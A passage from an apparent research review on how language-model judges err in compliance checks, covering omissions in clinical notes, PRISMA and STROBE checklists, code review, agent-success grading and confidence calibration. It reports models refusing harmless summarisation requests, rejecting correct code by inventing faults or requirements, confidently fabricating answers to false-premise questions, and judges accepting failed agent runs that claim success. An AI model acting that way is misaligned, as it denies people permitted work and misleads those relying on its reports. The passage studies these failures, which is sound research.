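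The fourth remedy was to change the wording of the prompt. Fox's company uses a judge in its own products whose prompt contains the line "omissions are NOT errors". If this line had been stopping the judge from reporting gaps it noticed, deleting it should have increased the share of omissions caught. Instead, the share fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

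This is the only remedy that raised detections without raising false alarms, which is the result predicted for a judge that notices omissions but holds back. A little of this judge's silence may therefore have been obedience or caution. But its paired discrimination was still only 0.556, far below its 0.886 on commissions under the original prompt.

Finally, Fox and colleagues used GEPA, an automated prompt optimiser, to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a model read what went wrong and propose a new version, and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the main search, it used 45 consultations for training and another 20 to decide which prompts to keep. On 47 consultations not used in the search, the winning prompt for the best judge changed paired discrimination by 0.004. With that prompt, the judge caught 11 of 131 omissions, compared with 17 with the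 original prompt, at the same false-alarm rate of 6.4%. An earlier search produced a prompt that flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues think all five remedies failed for the same reason. A judge that suspects a false statement can compare that statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to compare. The remedies changed how the judge looked or how it reported its findings, but none told it which fact to look for. (The two methods that did work both list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one.)

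### How far the clinical result carries

Fox and colleagues had the eight judges answer without written reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens, to match the cost limits of real products. The prompt searches worked under the same restriction. The winning prompt of the first search told the judge to list the transcript's facts before checking them, which takes more tokens than the judge had. The searches may therefore have failed more because of the token limit than because of the limits of prompting.

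When given room to reason, the simple completeness judge improved from a paired discrimination of 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of 131 omissions. A judge using a hand-written prompt with eight worked examples barely improved, from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also raised the scores on commissions, so the asymmetry between the two kinds of error didn't shrink. This result also points towards failing to notice, because it is not obvious why more thinking would help if the judges had merely been holding back.

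Most of the results are for one family of models. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. One of these judges was useful on single notes, catching about 20% of the omissions with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. If this is the judge that scored 0.683, as seems likely, the calculation above implies that it noticed about 37% of the omissions, nearly twice as many as it flagged. A lower threshold might then catch some of the omissions it noticed but didn't flag, although most of its misses would remain. The comparison between families isn't entirely fair, because the Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning.

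Results were also somewhat better on real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the best of the eight judges flagged 29.9% of those with a verified omission and 9.8% of those that a panel of models had cleared of omissions. Real notes tend to have more than one gap, which gives a judge more chances to notice one.

The lead author works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI applications, and the physician who checked samples of the data is also an author. No outside clinicians have labelled the benchmark's omissions. Fox and colleagues have released the benchmark, the prompts and all the judgements, so others can check the asymmetry.

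### Incomplete answers to patients

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models acting as judges could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question left out something important. The test used 540 answers from MedExpert, 34% of them incomplete, and 1,281 from OpenAI's HealthBench, 77% of them incomplete. The three judges were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM (a medical version of a Llama model) and GPT-5 Mini.

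Without a checklist, the AUC on HealthBench was between 0.50 and 0.66, and no judge exceeded an AUC of 0.56 on MedExpert with any method. If the threshold were set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review at least 90% of all answers.

DeLucia and colleagues then added worked examples, an instruction to search actively for missing information, and a series of reasoning steps to the prompt. With these additions, Llama flagged 47% of the incomplete answers on HealthBench, up from 4% with a simple three-point scale. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a shift in the threshold because the AUC "remains flat in all cases".

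The paper's own table contradicts this sentence. This judge's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, the largest change among the 12 comparisons of prompts with and without examples. Seven of the 12 AUCs rose and five fell, with an average change of less than 0.02, so "flat" fairly describes the average but not every case.

The rise still doesn't show that Llama became better at telling complete from incomplete answers. The false-alarm rates are more informative, and we can calculate them from the published precision and recall and the 77% share of incomplete answers. The table compares four judges on HealthBench before and after the prompt change.

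| Judge | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point scale | 4% → 47% | 1% → 28% | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.7 → 0.5 |
| Llama, five-point scale | 27% → 68% | 9% → 47% | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.7 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point scale | 39% → 57% | 16% → 42% | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point scale | 68% → 84% | 37% → 66% | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.8 → 0.6 |

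In all four cases, detections and false alarms both rose and $d'$ fell slightly. The first judge's initial $d'$ is very uncertain because it is based on about two false alarms, but there is no sign that it improved.

The AUC probably rose because the original grades were so uniform. If a judge gives almost every answer the same grade, nearly all comparisons are ties and the AUC is close to 0.5, even if the judge could have told some answers apart on a finer scale. The examples spread the grades out, so this ability could show up in the AUC. The other judges that had flagged almost nothing also tended to improve, while GPT-5 Mini, which had used the scale more evenly, got slightly worse on HealthBench.

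DeLucia and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the shift in threshold, despite the error about the AUC. Llama's criterion $c$ fell from about 2.1 to 0.3, so with the original prompt it was extremely reluctant to call an answer incomplete. But it was also poor at telling which answers were incomplete. With most of the reluctance removed, it flagged more than a quarter of the complete answers and still missed half of the incomplete ones.

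### What the judges wrote about their misses

The judges in this study also had to explain their verdicts, which helps make up for what the test cannot detect. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the explanations with the clinicians' comments in 8,759 cases where a judge had passed an incomplete answer. Depending on the method, between 49% and 77% of the explanations gave no sign that the judge had noticed the omission the clinician identified.

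In some of the other cases, the judge mentioned the omission but dismissed it as unimportant. This is the closest any of these experiments came to showing a judge notice a gap and let it pass. On the three-point scale, worked examples cut the share of misses with no sign of awareness from 77% to 50% and raised the share in which the judge played down the omission by 27 percentage points. The examples seem to have helped the judges notice more gaps, but not to treat them as important.

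An explanation may leave out something the model detected, and the model that sorted the explanations was one of the three judges. The same analysis also suggests that some correct verdicts were accidental. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. Recall counts verdicts regardless of the reasons for them, so it overstates how many omissions these judges found.

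Some of the disagreement is about what a good answer should contain. Unlike a compliance checker, most of these judges had no list of required items and had to decide this for themselves. In one setting, they checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria for that HealthBench question, one by one, and the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. But GPT-4.1 had created the reference labels by applying the same criteria to the same answers, so the result shows agreement between models rather than with clinicians, and DeLucia and colleagues discount it as circular.

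### GPT-4o on questions about a single item

All the evidence for failing to notice comes from open questions, in which a model has to find what is missing. Reluctance seems a more plausible explanation when the question names the item. On the yes-or-no questions about PRISMA items discussed earlier, GPT-4o's recall of about a third and false-alarm rate of 2.7% give a $d'$ of 1.5 and a criterion of 1.2, indicating fairly good discrimination but a very strict threshold. GPT-5's results give a $d'$ of 1.8 and a criterion close to zero.

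If GPT-4o's scores followed bell curves, it would catch about 78% of the deficient items once its threshold was low enough to raise as many false alarms as GPT-5, which caught 86%. Most of the difference between the two models would then come from their thresholds, and it would be reasonable to call GPT-4o "over-calibrated" on this task. GPT-4's behaviour in CTRAG also suggests that it held back, since it often reported finding no evidence but seldom called a control non-compliant.

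But the same two rates would result if GPT-4o clearly recognised about a third of the deficient items and noticed nothing wrong with the rest. In that case, lowering the threshold would mean flagging the remaining items at random, and GPT-4o would catch only about 48% at GPT-5's false-alarm rate. Yes-or-no answers can't show which estimate is closer, but researchers could find out by asking GPT-4o for the probability that each item is deficient and then varying the threshold.

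RCTBench falls between the two kinds of question, because its prompt named the items but left GPT-4o to go through them on its own. Even if GPT-4o is over-calibrated on single questions, that may explain only some of the faults it missed in RCTBench.

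## Models and tasks that lean towards yes or towards no

If GPT-4o is over-calibrated as He and colleagues suggest, it should also lean towards "compliant" on other tasks and under other prompts, while models that aren't over-calibrated should not. Several studies let us check this. Some gave many models the same task, and others gave one model the same task in different words.

### One checklist, twelve models

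The PRISMA study by Kataoka and colleagues is the best comparison of models on a single checklist. Models checked each systematic review against 53 yes-or-no items, 12 on the abstract and 41 on the main text. Ten models checked ten reviews from emergency medicine. Twelve models then checked ten reviews from rehabilitation to test whether the results held in another field. Finally, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max checked all 120 rehabilitation reviews in the collection.

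| Model | Reviews | Recall on non-compliant items | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10, emergency medicine | 33.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10, rehabilitation | 32.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10, emergency medicine | 85.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 10, rehabilitation | 55.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 120, rehabilitation | 49.3% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two fields, so its leniency on this task is stable. GPT-5 was much stricter with the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't make a model lenient. However, GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4o did not, which may partly explain the gap.

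The models needed the checklist to judge compliance well. When they got only the manuscript, their recall on non-compliant items averaged 31% and their false-alarm rate 45%, which is worse than guessing. With the checklist, recall rose to about 67% and false alarms fell to about 13%. Both errors became rarer, so the text of the requirements helped the models tell compliant items from non-compliant ones and didn't just change how readily they flagged items.

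The 120 reviews are also enough to compare individual items. Qwen3-Max passed every deficient review on 14 items, 338 cases in all, but caught nearly every deficiency on others.

| PRISMA item | Deficient reviews flagged | Sound reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, in the abstract | 112 of 113 | 3 of 7 |
| Certainty of the evidence, in the results | 75 of 77 | 1 of 43 |
| Changes to the registered protocol | 58 of 62 | 50 of 58 |
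| Outcomes for which the authors sought data | 0 of 68 | 0 of 52 |
| Methods for tabulating or displaying results | 0 of 92 | 0 of 28 |

The results in the first row are hard to reconcile with over-calibration, because a general reluctance to make negative claims would not produce them. An abstract that doesn't mention funding contains no explicit negative evidence, yet Qwen3-Max called the item unmet in 112 of 113 cases. It also answered "no" on changes to the protocol for 108 of the 120 reviews, including most of those that human reviewers had passed.

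The items that it always passed concern things that almost every systematic review contains, such as outcomes, tables and graphs, so a model can find related text even when the authors haven't defined their outcomes or described their methods of display. A funding statement, by contrast, is either in a 260-word abstract or not. Kataoka and colleagues note a similar pattern, with wrong passes spread over items about methodological detail.

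The misses are also very unevenly distributed. On 23 items, including the 14, Qwen3-Max flagged 18 of 690 deficient reviews, or 3%. On the other 23 items in the published list of wrong passes, it flagged 1,030 of 1,530, or 67%. A checker that detects some kinds of deficiency and fails to detect others would produce this pattern. Kataoka and colleagues didn't publish the same breakdown for GPT-4o. If its pattern is similar, the lower of the previous section's two estimates is more realistic, and GPT-4o catches about 48% of deficient items at GPT-5's false-alarm rate.

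### Lenient and strict readings of the same report

GPT-4o was also the most lenient of the three models that Tsybulnik and colleagues compared on 20 immunology trials. It gave five of the trials more than 90% of the available points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored none that high.

The models often disagreed about individual items. Weighted kappa, which counts a half-point disagreement as less serious than a full one, was 0.31 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.37 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.49 between Claude and Gemini. All three agreed almost completely on whether a report gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most about items that need judgement, such as losses after randomisation. Tsybulnik and colleagues think that the models find the same information but differ in how strictly they treat partial reporting. That is plausible, but kappa also falls when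 models notice different gaps, so the results fit either explanation.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026), a study of another checklist, found models that seemed stricter than people. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five human reviewers (from junior to senior) checked 17 rheumatology papers against STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. The papers' authors had also filled in the checklist. Agreement across all raters was 85%.

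Agreement was poor on some items about methods. Gemini and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on the item about how the authors had handled participants who dropped out. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models rely on literal wording and treat this information as missing if a paper doesn't state it clearly, whereas an experienced reviewer can often infer it from a table or flowchart.

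This is the opposite of the behaviour He and colleagues describe, but the prompt may well explain it. Bilgin and colleagues told the models not to infer missing details and showed them two papers with human scores, to set the standard for adequate reporting. They didn't examine the individual disagreements, so their explanation about literal wording is an interpretation. The models were arguably right where the senior reviewer had to infer the method, since Altman's principle is that readers shouldn't have to, but they missed the method where the flowchart stated it.

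### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled all 5,973 comments from six of the models, 453 of them as invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Because invalid comments are rare, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still be right about 91% of the time.

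Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. In signal detection terms, its $d'$ is 1.1, the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones, but its criterion is 0.4 rather than 1.2. On this evidence, Gemini was more willing to reject comments but no better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

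Models that judge computer-using agents also lean towards yes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models 1,019 recordings of agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones, and asked whether each task had succeeded. Human annotators had labelled 57% of the recordings as failures. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks. GPT-4o caught 69.0% of the failures and wrongly rejected 3.2% of the successes, while GPT-5 caught 87.9% and wrongly rejected 13.2%. A few models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned towards rejection.

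The recordings contain screenshots and the agent's account of what it did. Removing that account changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on the agent's account, so they easily mistake a failed run for a success when it ends with a claim of success. On 284 difficult recordings, many of which read like completed tasks, GPT-4o detected only 17.2% of the failures.

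Small models can be lenient too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested them as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, and reports that 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were acceptances of a wrong answer. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because that share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

### A minority veto and a corrected total

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies for agreeableness. They wanted to estimate what share of a model's comments are valid, so they measured success by the error in that estimate, not by the number of invalid comments caught.

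The first remedy is a simple majority vote among the 14 judges, which counts a comment as valid if at least eight accept it. The vote caught only 19.2% of invalid comments, because most judges accept most of them. The judges also failed to return a usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, and a missing verdict has the same effect as a vote against the comment. The largest error for any of the six labelled models fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the missing verdicts.

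Under a *minority veto*, a comment counts as invalid if a set number of judges reject it, however many accept it. Missing verdicts do no harm because only explicit rejections count. Jain and colleagues found that four rejections worked best, but they needed human labels to choose that number. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, and reduced the worst error to 2.8 points.

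The estimate improves more than the detection of invalid comments does. If those rates apply to all 5,973 labelled comments, the veto wrongly rejected about 248 valid comments and wrongly accepted about 313 invalid ones. These errors largely cancel out, so the estimated share of valid comments is 93.5%, close to the true 92.4%, even though the veto missed more than two-thirds of the invalid comments. Requiring fewer votes for a veto would catch more of them. But about a quarter of the invalid comments (the paper gives both 26% and 29%) were not rejected by any of the 14 judges, so even a single-vote veto would accept them.

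The second remedy leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the total. Let $g$ be the share of comments that are valid, $a$ the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and $r$ its recall on invalid ones. The share of all comments that the judge accepts is then

$$P = g\,a + (1-g)(1-r)$$

The first term covers valid comments that the judge rightly accepts and the second covers invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a raw pass rate is generally biased if the judge is imperfect. Solving for the true share gives

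$$g = \frac{P - (1-r)}{a - (1-r)}$$

Suppose that a judge with $a$ = 96% and $r$ = 25% accepts 93% of a model's comments. The true share of valid comments is then (0.93 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 86%. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's assumed recall. If $r$ were 30%, the same pass rate would imply a share of 88%.

Jain and colleagues estimate all these quantities together:

1. All 14 judges assess the comments of all 14 models, which gives 196 pass rates.
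2. An optimiser searches for the 42 numbers that best reproduce those pass rates: the true share for each model, and $a$ and $r$ for each judge.
3. Human labels for some of the models anchor the solution. The optimiser pays a penalty when its estimates depart from the labelled values, and the penalty weight for $r$ is ten times that for $a$.
4. To assess a new model, the judges go through its comments and the optimiser runs again with the extra pass rates.

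The labels are essential because a high pass rate could come from good comments or from a lenient judge, and the pass rates alone can't reliably separate the two. With no labelled models, the worst error averaged 15.8 points. One labelled model was enough to match the best vote, and five reduced the error to 1.2 points. That last figure compares somewhat too favourably with the veto's 2.8 points, because labelling five of the six models leaves only one to test, whereas the veto's figure is the worst of six errors.

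The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model. A journal could use a similar correction to estimate how many of its trial reports omit who assigned the patients, but not to identify which ones.

### Correct code that models reject

Code review is also a compliance check, since a program must do what its written requirement specifies. Here the models tend to err the other way, towards no. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested models on programs that were supposed to be correct, asking whether each one met its requirement. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 78.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 89.0% when it had to explain and then fix the code.

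Jin and Chen's later study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), added a faulty version of each program, so it measured both kinds of error. Farrag repeated it with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected. The older models' figures are for HumanEval and the newer models' are for 424 Python and Java programs whose labels Farrag had checked, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

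| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
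| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |

All 11 models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix than when they gave only a verdict. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, which is said to avoid definitive negative claims. On MBPP, a second set of Python tasks, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. On HumanEval, it accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs with the plain prompt and none with the longer ones.

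More careful analysis probably doesn't explain this shift in GPT-4o. Under the longest prompt, the model gives its verdict first, then an explanation if the answer was "no", and then a fix. GPT-4o doesn't reason in writing before it answers, so it had produced no extra analysis by the time it gave its verdict. The prompt had changed, however, so that most of it described what to do after a "no". Jin and Chen also found 61 answers in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, it rejected the program and then described it as if it were correct.

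When models rejected programs that were supposedly correct, they usually claimed specific faults and seldom objected to style. In 48% of 4,190 explanations, they alleged an error in the program's logic, often without a checkable example. They invented a requirement in another 14%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" in place of "at most") in 13%, and misread the requirement in 12%.

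Farrag's audit suggests that some of those claims were true. The original MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag ran stronger tests and then searched for inputs on which the "correct" programs would fail. This exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. He found 39 defective programs by examining rejected ones, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of them.

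With the labels corrected, the newer models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs under either prompt, so they still lean slightly towards "no".

The effect of the prompt has shrunk less in relative terms. On the original programs with the original scoring, asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied wrong rejections by 1.45 in Jin and Chen's study and by 1.37 in Farrag's. Models also still differ widely. In RTLReview-Bench, a test on computer chip designs that Farrag cites, 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

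Other prompts can reduce wrong rejections. In their first study, Jin and Chen asked the models to summarise what the program should do, describe what it does and compare the two. GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. A prompt that had it list the obligations and check each one reduced them to 28.0%, but raised them on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. The study included no faulty programs, so it could not test whether the prompts that reduced wrong rejections also made the models miss more faults.

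Running code can help correct a model's wrong rejections. In a later study, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved identically or only the fix failed. GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%. Documents such as trial reports can't be run to check whether a suggested correction was necessary.

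### The wording of the question

The format of a question might itself make a model lean towards yes or no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking five models, including GPT-4o, about legal texts. The models first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered a yes-or-no question about the first option, such as "Is this clause valid?" On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time but answered "no" to the equivalent question 63% of the time. The other four models also answered "no" more often than they chose the second option.

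Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whatever it means. His results for "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" don't support this. A "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. GPT-4o answered "valid" to the neutral question 63% of the time and "no" to this one 43% of the time, and the other models' shares fell too. The models seem to reject whatever option the question puts forward. A preference for the first listed option could also explain part of the fall, because the neutral question always listed "valid" first.

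The effect isn't even consistent within one model. In German, the yes-or-no format made GPT-4o less likely to reject the first option (63%, down from 83%). But the English result matters for PRISMA because Kataoka and colleagues also used English yes-or-no questions. If anything, that format should have made GPT-4o stricter, so it probably didn't cause the model's leniency.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024), reported that models lean towards "false". It gave models a passage and a statement of the form "The answer to this question is yes", and asked whether the statement was true. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. GPT-4 rejected 26% of the true statements and accepted 18% of the false ones. The figures were 47% and 22% for ChatGPT, and 57% and 27% for Mistral 7B.

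The questions often required several steps of reasoning from facts in the passage. In one example, ChatGPT was asked whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. It rejected both "yes" and "no" as the answer, arguing each time that quartz doesn't directly sustain life. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the passages and statements first, it tended to write that there was no relevant information, and its wrong rejections rose to 45%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have treated missing information as grounds for a negative verdict, which is the opposite of what over-calibration would predict.

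Worked examples in a prompt can also bias a judge, though perhaps only towards acceptance. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. An equal excess of rejections had almost no effect. The example in Jain and colleagues' prompt begins with a comment labelled valid, which may have made their judges more likely to accept.

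### GPT-4o in both directions

Enough of these studies tested GPT-4o to check whether its leniency is consistent across tasks. The table includes GPT-5 where the same study also tested it. The last two columns assume that the scores are normally distributed, and a positive criterion $c$ means reluctance to flag.

| Task | Model | Recall on faults | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
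| PRISMA items | GPT-4o | 33.9% | 2.7% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| PRISMA items | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 22.8% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Recordings of agents | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 3.2% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Recordings of agents | GPT-5 | 87.9% | 13.2% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval, verdict only | GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval, explanation and fix | GPT-4o | 100% | 73.2% | undefined | below −1.3 |

Part of the leaning does come from the model. GPT-4o was more reluctant to flag than GPT-5 on both tasks that they shared. On the recordings the two had the same $d'$, so they differed there only in threshold. But GPT-4o's criterion also changes sign between tasks. It rejected a quarter of correct programs with a plain yes-or-no prompt and three-quarters with a longer one, which a model that avoided definitive negative claims in general wouldn't do. The diagnosis by He and colleagues therefore doesn't hold for GPT-4o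 in general, although it may still hold for its behavior on checklists.

The tasks differ in at least three ways that could explain the change, one of which is whether the prompt asks for faults. In code review, asking for an explanation and a fix made every model stricter. But asking for faults is not enough to make a model strict. The prompt from He and colleagues asked only for faults and inapplicable items, and GPT-4o still caught at most 18% of the non-compliant items.

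The default answer also matters. On RCTBench, items passed by default, while the STROBE prompt included an instruction not to infer missing details. But GPT-4o was still lenient when Kataoka and colleagues removed the default by requiring an explicit answer for every item.

The third difference is what the model can point to as evidence, and this explanation fits the most results. In a program, almost any line can prompt an objection, justified or not, and even a missing step shows up as wrong output for some input. When an agent fails but reports success, the most conspicuous text supports "yes". A trial report or systematic review that omits a detail usually still discusses the subject, so the model can quote text in favour of "compliant" but has none to quote against it.

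This would also explain why Qwen3-Max passed every review that did not say how it displayed its results but caught nearly every abstract that lacked a funding statement. The clinical notes in the previous section are more direct evidence, because the same judges using the same prompts easily found false statements there but hardly ever found omissions.

A model judge can be too strict about omissions when it has the specific content to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to questions about statutes against the official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that human raters had accepted and accepted only 3% of those they had rejected. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were accurate but left out detail. An official answer contains that detail, whereas a checklist names only the kind of information required.

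No study has varied all three factors on the same documents, so their relative importance is uncertain. A direct test would be to plant omissions and false statements in the same trial reports and ask models about them with and without a request for a correction.

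## Comparison with over-confidence, and what training could explain

Researchers usually find that language models are over-confident, meaning that they are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. In a compliance check, a single wrong verdict can be both over-confident and too cautious about reporting a missing item, even though the two seem like opposites.

### Stated confidence against accuracy

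Researchers usually test for over-confidence by asking a model factual questions, having it state the probability that each answer is right, and comparing the average probability with the share of right answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, and six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

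The models were over-confident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all were under-confident on science questions and school reading tests, which were much easier for them. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables then give the real probability for a guess $\hat{y}$ and a margin of $r$ years:

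$$p = \sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that such a person reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

| LifeEval results | Stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| All models, margin of 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| All models, margin of 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Five reasoning models, all margins | 53.5% | 54.2% |
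| Six chat models, all margins | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, all margins | 59.8% | 54.5% |

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. Confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. If this also holds for compliance checking, models should be most over-confident about omissions, the items they most often get wrong.

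One of the six question sets, HaluEval, resembles a compliance check because the models rated the probability that a given answer was correct, rather than answering the questions. 52% of the answers were correct, and the models' average rating was higher than that. An over-confident model on this task leans towards accepting answers, as a lenient compliance checker does.

Somewhat newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better. Choosing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

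A quarter of these questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the better models tended to give a probability of 25%, even though their answers were right more often than that. So when a prompt asks for a probability, some models do express uncertainty, and even overstate it.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined model reports that cover dozens of benchmarks and found that none of the reports included them.

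### A model that invents answers and refuses harmless requests

A model can also appear over-confident on one task and over-cautious on another. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUC 0.47). About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

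The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model should have challenged the premise or declined to answer, but it confidently invented answers to 69% of these questions. Three comparable small models did so for 7% to 26%. Yet Apple's model also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting barely changed how often it refused.

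Pandey and colleagues argue that a single badly set threshold can't explain both failures, because loosening it would increase the inventions and tightening it would increase the refusals. Their argument rules out one threshold shared by both tasks, but not a separate threshold for each. The refusals may well come from safety training or a content filter, which have little to do with doubt about facts.

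The false premises are closer to compliance checking because the right response is a negative claim that there is no such thing. The Apple model looks reluctant because it failed to make such claims, but what it said instead also makes it look over-confident.

The model also had some uncertainty that it didn't report, since its answers to the same false-premise question varied between attempts even though it stated each with near-certainty. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 76 of these questions and withheld the answer if the samples disagreed, confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%.

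Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models put their confidence into words in *Relying on the Unreliable*. In 2023, they gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked them to express confidence, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers they called certain were wrong.

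Zhou and colleagues call this a reluctance to express uncertainty, which differs from the reluctance that He and colleagues suspect in GPT-4o. A model that avoids "I'm not sure" should give definite verdicts, including negative ones. In experiments on trivia questions, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on statements that began "I'm certain". An editor will probably also read a bare "compliant" as a confident verdict.

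### Avoiding "no" means saying "yes"

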